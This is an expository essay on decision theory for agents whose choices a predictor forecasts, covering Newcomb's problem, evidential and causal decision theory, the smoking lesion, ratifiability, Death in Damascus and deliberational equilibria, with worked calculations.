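# Decision theories for agents whose choices are predicted by others

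## Choices that have already been predicted, and the two standard rules

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the result. Its standard advice is to weigh the possible results of each act by their probability and take the act with the best average. This works for bets on dice or the weather, which do not depend on how the gambler thinks. It works less well when another party, called a predictor, has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast before she chooses. A predictor may be a person, a program or a mechanism. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how to choose in such cases, and they have proposed several rival rules. The two oldest are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). They agree whenever an act is evidence only for the things it causes. That condition fails with a good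 predictor, because the act is also evidence of the earlier forecast, which it did not cause.

### Newcomb's problem and the psychological twin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the central puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor has since gone, and the contents of the boxes will not change. The agent knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor has a good record. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been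 correct 99% of the time.

Nearly everyone who one-boxes gets a million dollars and nearly everyone who two-boxes gets a thousand, which looks like an excellent reason to one-box. The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and in both cases the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students and reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, yet "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem" (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

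Professional philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, its latest survey of the profession, 39.03% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. Among those who picked a side, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by roughly 56 to 44. Another 714 philosophers skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. PhilPapers warns against comparing these totals with its 2009 results, which came from a different population.

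The same conflict appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they reason in the same way. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each twin $1,000,000 and mutual defection earns each $1,000, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating is very good evidence that the other twin cooperates too, but it doesn't cause the other twin to cooperate.

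The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it. Each also receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand, and neither can affect what the other does. The only apparent difference is that in Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction that the agent will leave her own thousand.

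Lewis removes this difference in stages. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Making the forecast early is just a convenient way to guarantee this. Nor does anyone have to form a belief about the agent, since a machine could run a process whose outcome would warrant a prediction and pay out accordingly. The best such process is a simulation that places a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and checks whether it takes its thousand. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner, and with that substitution the two problems have the same payoff table.

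| | Predictor forecast one-boxing, or twin cooperates | Predictor forecast two-boxing, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica, but Lewis argues that a poor replica is enough, because the two lines of thought conflict even when predictions are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If he is right, nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction, since prisoner's dilemmas are common. Lewis himself would take both boxes and would defect, even against a partner who was certain to decide as he did.

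### Why states must be independent of acts

The ordinary method for evaluating acts helps explain where the two answers come from. An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome, and for the boxes one dollar can count as one unit. A state is a way the world might be in the respects that matter, so that an act and a state together settle an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of her credence in each state times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some, in which case calculating expected utilities seems unnecessary.

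The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example where the shortcut fails. A student reasons that whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, she would have more fun not studying, so not studying dominates. This is a mistake because studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Suppose also that passing is worth 1 to her after studying and 5 without it, and failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 without it. She should study, because studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

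The remedy is to require that the states be independent of the acts, but "independent" can mean several things. Logical independence is too weak, because it requires only that every combination of act and state be possible, and the student's states meet that requirement. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if supposing the act leaves the agent's credence in the state unchanged. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Both kinds of independence fail in the student's case, because studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. In Newcomb's problem only probabilistic independence fails, because the agent's act is strong evidence about whether the opaque box is full but cannot influence whether it is, so she has to choose which kind to require. Requiring probabilistic independence gives EDT, and requiring causal independence gives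 CDT.

### The two formulas at 99% accuracy

EDT ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them. In practice an evidential theorist need not hunt for probabilistically independent states at all. She can keep any convenient states and let her credence in them vary with the act:

EDT value of A = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here Cr(S | A) is the credence in state S on the supposition that the agent does A, u(A & S) is the utility of the resulting outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the states. At 99% accuracy, the sums for Newcomb's problem are:

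One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares once give the value of one-boxing as $999,000, a slip they do not repeat in the same calculation for their own theory.) However, Cr(S | A) is defined only if the agent's credence in A is above zero, so an EDT agent already certain that she will two-box cannot compare the two options, and she two-boxes.

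CDT ranks acts by the expected utility they would bring about, holding fixed what they do not cause. The credences in its formula do not vary with the act:

CDT value of A = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

Each K is a state that the agent cannot causally influence. In Lewis's 1981 formulation of CDT, K is a full account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea of CDT to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional credence with the credence in a subjunctive conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version with causal graphs, in which the agent imagines setting her act directly and recalculates only the act's effects. All of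 these versions recommend the same choice of boxes.

Let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. CDT gives:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy may well affect p, since an agent who expects to two-box should also expect an empty box, but it doesn't affect the comparison because p cancels out.

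Under EDT accuracy is decisive, though less of it than one might expect. Write R for the predictor's accuracy and assume that it is the same for both choices. EDT favours one-boxing when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, so the condition becomes 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. This is a numerical example of Lewis's point about poor replicas. In his general formula, the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the two accuracies differ, the threshold applies to their average. Even when the small prize is a tenth the size of the large one, the rules conflict at any accuracy above 55%.

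### The smoking lesion

The two formulas reflect different ideas of what a choice is for. An EDT agent picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had performed, while a CDT agent picks the act that does the most good and gives no weight to good news in itself. Causal theorists have a standard example in which choosing an act because it would be good news looks foolish.

Suppose smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. Gibbard and Harper saw that the calculation for Newcomb's problem also applies here, with refraining in place of one-boxing and smoking in place of two-boxing. An EDT agent again compares $990,000 for refraining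 with $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because she either has the lesion or lacks it, and refraining would not change that.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a similar historical case, in which tobacco companies promoted the idea that a common genetic cause explained the link between smoking and cancer, hoping that people who believed this would keep smoking. In the book's model, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and her credence in getting cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Under EDT, the expected utility of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so smokers should have quit even if they believed the industry's explanation.

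Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. An agent following functional decision theory, the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, one-boxes and smokes. The lesion case is problematic as evidence against EDT, though, and even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, call it "badly confused". If EDT agents never smoke, then smoking cannot correlate with the lesion in a population of EDT agents. For the correlation to hold, the agent must live among people who decide differently from her and not know that they do. She must also not know her own desires, because the lesion works by creating a desire to smoke.

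### The tickle defence

The best-known defence of EDT starts from this last weakness. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent who notices her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. This craving, called a "tickle", screens off the lesion from the act, so once she takes it into account, smoking no longer changes her credence that she has the lesion. Her EDT and CDT calculations then agree, and she smokes.

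Ellery Eells generalised the idea in the 1980s. He argued that any hidden factor behind a rational agent's choice must work through her beliefs and desires, which she can know by introspection. Richard Jeffrey, the founder of evidential decision theory (EDT), gave a related argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of her deliberation. The defence is a problem for anyone who favours EDT because it recommends taking one box. The same reasoning applies to the predictor as much as to the lesion, so an EDT agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will take both boxes.

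Brian Skyrms found a reason to doubt that deliberation gets that far, which Huttegger (2023) reconstructs in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. In his model, an agent gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher EDT value. With these payoffs, that act is one-boxing only while her credence in a full box given one-boxing exceeds her credence in a full box given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed, in the spirit of Eells and Jeffrey, that this gap closes as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. An undecided agent starts with a wide gap, so she drifts towards one-boxing. The gap shrinks as she nears certainty, and she stops when it reaches 0.001, where the two acts have equal value. If she drifts any further, two-boxing has the higher value and she moves back. She ends up almost sure that she will one-box, but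 never certain. Only an agent who starts out nearly certain of two-boxing settles on it.

Huttegger repairs this by letting the gap close whether or not the agent is certain of her act. In his model the agent's conditional credences are themselves variables, and they move towards each other as long as she keeps learning about her own inclinations. A tie between the acts no longer ends her deliberation, since she has no reason to stop while her act still carries information she has not absorbed. She may move towards one-boxing at first, but once the gap falls below the critical value, two-boxing looks better and she moves towards it instead. Under these assumptions, every path that starts in the interior of the model ends with her certain that she will two-box.

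However, the gap must close, and Huttegger does not think it always will. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by reflection. Her act then remains evidence of the prediction even after she reflects, and she may still one-box. Huttegger says such an agent lacks "integrity", meaning that she does not regard her choice as coming purely from her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. Lewis had earlier accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge, but objected that decision theory should also serve people who fall short of that. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best version of each theory.

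That answer is fair, but the condition it leaves is still demanding. A predictor with 50.05% accuracy would produce a gap of 0.001, so the agent has to believe that, given everything she knows about herself, the predictor is practically guessing. A smoker who feels a craving might be able to believe something close to this, but someone facing a machine that has read her brain in ways she cannot may have no grounds to believe it.

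### The argument from dominance

Two-boxers usually want an argument that does not presuppose CDT, and dominance seems to supply one. According to this argument, the agent should take both boxes because doing so yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

As it stands, the argument relies on a dominance principle that nobody accepts. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, illustrate this with a trustworthy extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays $10. Whether or not the windshield is going to break, she is better off not having paid, so not paying dominates. But not paying is foolish when a new windshield costs $1,000. The usual repair restricts dominance to states over which the agent knows she has no causal influence. This restricted principle, causal dominance, doesn't apply to the moviegoer, because paying affects whether her windshield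 breaks. It still requires two-boxing, because the agent knows her choice can't affect what is in the opaque box.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, and they think this restricted principle is also false. In one of their counterexamples, a firefighter has worked out which of three doors to use but has lost the card with her calculations. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and the outer doors scored 0 and 10, but not which outer door got which score, and people will die if she stops to recalculate. She should go through the middle door even if, unknown to her, the right-hand door causally dominates it.

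Their other counterexample does not involve forgetfulness. An agent must press a white button or a black one, and receives whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box matching the button he expected her not to press, and left the other box empty. She earns a $5 bonus if she presses with her right hand. But the predictor scanned only half of her brain, so he is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and no better than chance about left-handed ones. Wherever the money is, pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, so left-handed presses are causally dominated. Yet left-handed presses earn $50 on average, compared with $15 for right-handed ones. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent uses her left hand.

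A one-boxer will welcome this, since it looks like Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. Spencer and Wells deny that the two cases are alike. One-boxers do tend to end up richer, but they choose in rooms that contain over a million dollars, while two-boxers choose in rooms that contain a thousand. In the button case every room contains $105, so the left-handers don't win more because their rooms hold more money. The cases also differ in what the agent can know. Someone who sets out to follow CDT in Newcomb's problem can be confident that she will two-box and that CDT requires it. In the button case, as soon as she is confident that she will press white with her right hand, she should think that the money is in the black box.

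They replace this premise with one based on an act's actual value, which is the value of the outcome that would result from it. Agents often don't know which act has the highest actual value. If a middle box holds $9, and one of two outer boxes holds $10 and the other nothing, taking the $10 has the highest actual value, but a sensible person who doesn't know where it is takes the $9. They argue that when an agent can know which act has the highest actual value, and can still know it on the supposition that she performs that act, she is rationally required to perform it. In Newcomb's problem she has this knowledge about two-boxing, even though she can't tell whether it will bring her $1,000 or $1,001,000. She has no such knowledge in the button and burning-building cases, so the new premise yields two-boxing without running into those counterexamples.

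*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with a simpler example. Imagine a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in them, and will signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so you can take her advice without looking at the signal, or even without having the friend. An exercise in the book uses this idea to raise a problem for EDT. The predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays £100,000. An EDT agent pays, because once she has seen inside she will take both boxes whatever is there, and two-boxing is evidence of an empty box. With the book's figure of 95% accuracy, she expects £51,000 if she looks and £850,000 if she pays and one-boxes without looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only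 CDT respects the value of information.

Spencer and Wells think a one-boxer must deny that the objectively best act is the one with the highest actual value. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, suggested a substitute to them: rank acts by what the agent would expect from each if she knew every fact that is probabilistically independent of her choice. The contents of the opaque box are not among those facts, so one-boxing ranks highest. Spencer and Wells accept that this is coherent but find it hard to believe. Suppose the agent with the three boxes thinks she is very slightly intuitive, so that reaching for a box is weak evidence that the $10 is in it. On Ahmed's measure, the objectively best act is then to take the $9, even though the $10 is in the right-hand box.

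Yudkowsky and Soares object to an earlier step in the argument. They observe that two-boxing dominates only if one imagines the act changing while the forecast stays fixed, and whether to imagine it that way is what is in dispute. Each rule defines the alternatives differently and so has its own notion of dominance. This objection seems right about dominance, and it also applies to the replacement argument, because "the outcome that would result" already holds the forecast fixed. Spencer and Wells have clarified the two-boxer's commitments and removed a false premise, but they have not found a premise that a determined one-boxer has to accept.

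### Newcomb problems that could really happen

Another way to make progress is to change the examples. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (August 2026), the statistician Radford Neal blames the long stalemate on the use of a fantastical predictor. He points out that EDT and CDT conflict once the predictor is 50.05% accurate, and that statistical patterns are enough to reach that accuracy.

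Neal states what a genuine Newcomb problem requires. The agent must have ample time to think after the boxes are closed, since otherwise her thinking might influence the forecast. She must care only about the money from this one round. Most importantly, nothing she knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, may alter her credence that the forecast is correct given the act she takes. Eells's self-aware agent violates this last condition, so on Neal's definition the tickle defence describes an agent who is not facing Newcomb's problem.

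Neal's simplest mechanism sorts people into categories and forecasts whatever most people in the category have done before. Even this is easy to get wrong. Neal discusses a published vignette in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and correctly forecasts two-boxing. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always two-box, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and her own choice tells her nothing more about it. The problem returns if she has only just begun her studies, has no idea what her fellow students think, and regards herself as typical of them. Her inclination is then evidence of theirs, and so of the forecast. If she thinks that an earlier career in military intelligence makes her unusual, she loses that evidence and the problem disappears again.

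Neal thinks that two-boxing is plainly rational in realistic cases like these, and he adds a simpler "impersonal" Newcomb problem to extend everyday intuitions about causes to the standard one. Unlike Lewis, he groups the prisoner's dilemma with the impersonal version, but he agrees with Lewis that the prisoner should defect. The concrete cases support his view only as far as readers share his reaction to them. Nozick supposed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but Neal expects that many people would take only one. Still, the cases are a problem for anyone who would take both boxes at 60% but only one at 99%. EDT already requires one-boxing at 60%, so that person has given up EDT and needs some other reason for one-boxing at 99%.

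Neal offers such a reason, based on causation. He argues that a predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation will be conscious, and its experience will be indistinguishable from the participant's. A participant considering the boxes then cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the box. Neal concludes that in this case CDT itself recommends one-boxing. He also finds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations to improve the forecast, a participant may do best to choose at random.

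## Rules that use the agent's own forecast of the choice

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT doesn't need to estimate how likely the opaque box is to be full, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever that probability is. In many other problems with predictors, the best act depends on the forecast, so the agent has to estimate what the forecast was, and her own inclinations are evidence about it. As she leans towards an act, her estimate shifts, and CDT may then recommend a different act. Philosophers call this decision instability, and several have tried to solve it with rules that take into account the agent's expectations about her own choice.

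### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

Gibbard and Harper took their example of instability from an old story. A man meets Death in a market in Damascus, and Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man the next day. The man flees overnight to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

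In the decision problem based on this, Death has already forecast where the agent will be and committed to going there. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and neither choice will affect where Death waits. If she is inclined to go to Aleppo, she should think Death is probably there, and CDT recommends staying. Once she is inclined to stay, she should think Death is probably in Damascus, and CDT recommends leaving.

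Few people feel strongly about which city she should choose. Andy Egan's psychopath button (2007) is meant to provoke a clearer reaction. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, puts numbers on the case. Pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. It would be 0.9 on the supposition that he presses and 0 on the supposition that he doesn't. At the outset, the causal utility of pressing (its value under CDT) is

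0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

So CDT recommends pressing. But suppose Paul makes up his mind to press and notices that he has done so. His credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the causal utility of pressing becomes

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

(Arntzenius prints −80 by mistake.) Not pressing is now much better. But if Paul decides not to press, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10 again.

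Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational and offers the case as a counterexample to CDT. Ahmed (2010) replies in *Smokers and psychos* that such cases add nothing to the existing argument against CDT, and that anyone who still accepts CDT after considering Newcomb's problem should not be persuaded by them to give it up. Arntzenius has some sympathy with this. He has no strong intuition about the button and can see why a causal theorist would press it, since pressing is only evidence of being a psychopath, not a cause of it. He is more troubled that Paul can foresee regretting whatever he decides. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is in a better position, because she may wish the opaque box had been full but never wishes she had left the thousand dollars behind.

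Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, objects that the instability is predictable. The agent in Damascus knows before she decides that deciding on Aleppo would be evidence that Death is there. Under CDT, this gives her a reason to reconsider once she has decided, although she could have taken it into account from the start.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for this kind of problem in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act would still look best by the credences the agent would have once she had finally decided on it. Jeffrey hoped that requiring decisions to be ratifiable would bring EDT into line with CDT on Newcomb's problem.

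Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the test precise. Write U(B | A) for the causal utility of B on the supposition that the agent does A:

U(B | A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × u(B & K)

As before, each K is a state that the agent cannot influence. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. U(A | A) equals the EDT value of A, so the test compares that value with the expected value of each alternative, where the probability of each K is conditional on her doing A.

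Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate. If the agent one-boxes, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing would be worth $991,000. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable. If she two-boxes, two-boxing is worth $11,000 and one-boxing would be worth $10,000. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, as Jeffrey wanted.

Despite this success, EDT still relies on causal notions. Skyrms points out that the test works only if someone has first identified states that the acts cannot influence, and an agent who can do that could simply calculate causal utilities. Jeffrey reported another difficulty, which he credited to Bas van Fraassen. Two clones in a prisoner's dilemma may each decide what to do and still be slightly unsure of carrying it out. What one does may then remain evidence about what the other does, even after both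 have decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case. Paul Weirich and William Harper instead developed ratifiability within CDT.

A rule that permits only ratifiable acts has two gaps. In some problems it forbids everything the agent can do, since neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, and neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable for Paul. In other problems there are too many ratifiable acts. Skyrms imagines a "Nice Demon" who always forecasts correctly and rewards the agent for acting as forecast, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on either would expect nothing from switching. Yet an undecided agent would surely prefer to end up with 2. CDT's recommendation depends on what she already expects to do.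 If her credence in the first act is 0.9, the first act has a causal utility of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second has 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. CDT then recommends the first act, and the more she leans towards it, the stronger the recommendation becomes.

Even a unique ratifiable act can be unattractive. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes three boxes, of which the agent may take one. A demon has filled them according to his forecast:

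| | Forecast red | Forecast green | Forecast transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Suppose that the demon is never wrong. Taking red is not ratifiable, because a person who takes it should believe that green holds £130. Taking green is not ratifiable either, because either of the other boxes would have paid more. Only taking the transparent box is ratifiable, since every box then pays £100 and switching would gain nothing. But everyone who takes the red box gets £120, so a person who insists on a ratifiable act gets £20 less than a person who takes red.

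Skyrms also proves that an agent with enough self-knowledge must be certain of choosing an act that is already ratifiable. She must know that she will maximise causal utility, and know which act she will choose after each thing she might learn, including how she will break ties. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must be certain from the outset that she will two-box. In a problem without ratifiable acts, nobody can have this self-knowledge. Skyrms's example is a "Mean Demon", who correctly forecasts the agent's act and makes her lose 50 if she does the first and 100 if she does the second. An agent who faces the demon without assuming that she knows how she will break ties can consistently believe that she will maximise, but only if her credence is 2/3 in the first act and 1/3 in the second, which makes the two acts tie.

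### Deliberation as a gradual process

Those fractions suggest a different way to use CDT. Skyrms, Arntzenius and James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, treat the first calculation of causal utilities as the start of deliberation. The agent's initial credence about what she will do gives her a credence about the forecast. She calculates the causal utility of each act and becomes somewhat more confident that she will do the better one. That changes her credence about the forecast, so she repeats the calculation until it gives her no reason to change her mind. Skyrms's model of EDT deliberation in Newcomb's problem has the same structure, but here causal utility guides each step.

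An asymmetric version of Death in Damascus shows how this works. Suppose that survival is worth 1,000, that the journey to Aleppo costs 100, and that Death's forecasts are perfect. Let a be the agent's credence that she will go to Aleppo. Because Death is never wrong, a is also her credence that Death is in Aleppo. If she goes to Aleppo, she gets −100 if Death is there and 900 if he is not. If she stays in Damascus, she gets 1,000 if Death is in Aleppo and 0 if he is not. The causal utilities are:

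Going to Aleppo: a × (−100) + (1 − a) × 900 = 900 − 1,000a

Staying in Damascus: a × 1,000 + (1 − a) × 0 = 1,000a

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Causal utility of going | Causal utility of staying | Credence moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 700 | 200 | Aleppo |
| 0.40 | 500 | 400 | Aleppo |
| 0.45 | 450 | 450 | neither |
| 0.60 | 300 | 600 | Damascus |
| 1.00 | −100 | 1,000 | Damascus |

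The two acts tie when 900 − 1,000a = 1,000a, which gives a = 0.45. If the agent takes small enough steps, she ends up at this value wherever she starts, and each act then has a causal utility of 450.

She will receive far less than 450, because Death is always right. She gets 0 if she stays and −100 if she goes. If many agents stopped at this point and 45% of them went to Aleppo, they would receive −45 on average. The figure of 450 would be correct if Death's location had the same odds but were independent of hers. She would then survive 49.5% of the time, which is worth 495, and lose an average of 45 to travel. CDT deliberately ignores the connection between her act and Death's location. A causal theorist can fairly reply that 450 was meant only for comparing the acts, not for forecasting her winnings. But the comparison is also strange, because the acts tie and CDT gives her no reason to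 avoid losing 100 on a journey that she is certain will not save her. EDT values staying at 0 and going at −100, so an EDT agent stays.

The same process leaves Paul nearly but not quite resolved to leave the button alone. If his credence that he will press is p, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9p, and the causal utility of pressing is 10 − 99p. This equals 0, the value of not pressing, when p is 10/99, or about 0.10. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11. (Arntzenius gives 10/110 and 9/110, but the two acts do not tie at those credences.)

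Arntzenius shows that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always an equilibrium, meaning a set of credences that revision leaves unchanged. There must be finitely many acts and states, and revision must be continuous, so that small changes in the agent's credences produce only small changes in her revised credences. His proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

A decision problem may also have several equilibria. With the Nice Demon, the agent is in equilibrium if she is certain of the first act, if she is certain of the second, or if her credence in the first is exactly 2/3, though this last equilibrium is unstable. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent will be in an equilibrium with the highest utility available, which here means being certain of the second act. This requirement also rules out being certain of taking the transparent box. That is an equilibrium with a utility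 of £100, but a credence of 2/3 in red and 1/3 in green is an equilibrium with a utility of £110. As in Damascus, the agent would receive less than this utility suggests, because people who took red two-thirds of the time and green one-third would average about £103.

### Randomising against a predictor

An agent can be 45% confident that she will go to Aleppo without using a device that sends her there 45% of the time. Arntzenius insists on this distinction when he calls an equilibrium a "mixed decision", a term he borrows from game theory. On his tentative view, making a mixed decision just means having particular credences about one's acts at the end of deliberation. He admits that this is odd, because decision theory then evaluates credences instead of acts. But people rarely have a suitable chance device, and an agent who does have one faces a different problem with more options.

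The agent is much more likely to survive in that different problem. Suppose she can toss a fair coin to choose her city, and Death cannot foresee how it will land. She has an even chance of escaping him wherever he is, and she makes the journey half the time, which lowers her expected payoff by 50. Her expected payoff is therefore 500 − 50 = 450. This equals the earlier figure, but here it is a true average of what she would receive.

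When the journey is free and Death is equally likely to be in either city if she tosses the coin, tossing is ratifiable, because going straight to either city would give her the same chance of survival. When the journey has a cost and she still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, tossing is worth 450 and staying is worth 500, so after deciding to toss she would rather stay. Tossing is then ratifiable only if she thinks that, given that she tosses, Death has a 45% chance of being in Aleppo.

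Skyrms warns against assuming that randomising will always help the agent. The predictor may foresee the result of the toss, in which case Death is always in the city she goes to and her average payoff is −50. The predictor may also foresee that she will randomise and punish her for it. If the penalty is large enough, tossing the coin stops being ratifiable and the original problem returns. A predictor who responded to her credences could cause even more trouble. Arntzenius considers one who pays a large sum if her final credences fall short of certainty and nothing if she is certain. The payment changes abruptly at certainty, so his proof that an equilibrium exists no longer applies. He sets such predictors aside because he thinks physical laws are probably continuous, in which case no physical system could respond so abruptly.

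Skyrms also mentions that randomising may have a cost. Suppose the coin costs 1. Buying it gives the agent an even chance of survival, and without it she is certain to die. At her equilibrium, however, CDT assigns 450 to each city and 449 to the coin, so she refuses to buy it. Whatever she believes about where Death is, at least one city has a causal utility of 450 or more, so CDT never recommends paying anything for the coin. Ahmed raised an objection of this kind in 2014. It seems more damaging than the psychopath button because it doesn't rely on a delicate intuition about evidence. A causal theorist has to maintain that one of the cities is in fact safe and that going there would be better than tossing a coin. This is true, but the agent cannot make use of it because her every choice has been foreseen.

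### Whether foreseeable regret matters

Arntzenius defends his version of CDT with the principle that an agent is not being rational if she can foresee that she will regret her decision. He names the principle after the singer Edith Piaf. To argue for it, he compares the agent's later self to a friend who shares all her current beliefs and desires but has extra information that he may not pass on. If the friend advises her to do something, she should do it. Her later self will also have learned more, so if she already knows what her later self will advise, she should follow that advice now.

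He first uses the principle against EDT. Mary plays a small version of Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1, in which the predictor is 90% reliable. She types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. Beforehand, EDT values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. Once she has seen the contents, EDT values two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing whatever she saw, provided she no longer fully trusts her memory of what she typed. She could have predicted this change of mind. CDT avoids such predictable changes of mind in Newcomb's problem but not in the psychopath button case, where Paul regrets either decision as soon as he makes it. If Paul stops at an equilibrium, he does not prefer one act while planning to do the other.

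Paul still has to act, though, and if he presses, he learns that he has pressed and wishes he hadn't. Joyce accepts this consequence in his reply to Egan. Joyce, like Huttegger, holds that a decision is fully rational only if the agent makes it after taking in all the information available to her. Paul's first calculation fails this requirement because it leaves out what his growing inclination to press reveals about him. CDT therefore does not recommend pressing on the basis of the initial 8.9, although Egan assumed it did. Once Paul has taken in the information, the two acts tie and he may pick either. He may regret his choice, but Joyce doesn't think this shows that he chose badly, since the regret comes from something he learned only by choosing. Arntzenius thinks the regret does count against the act.

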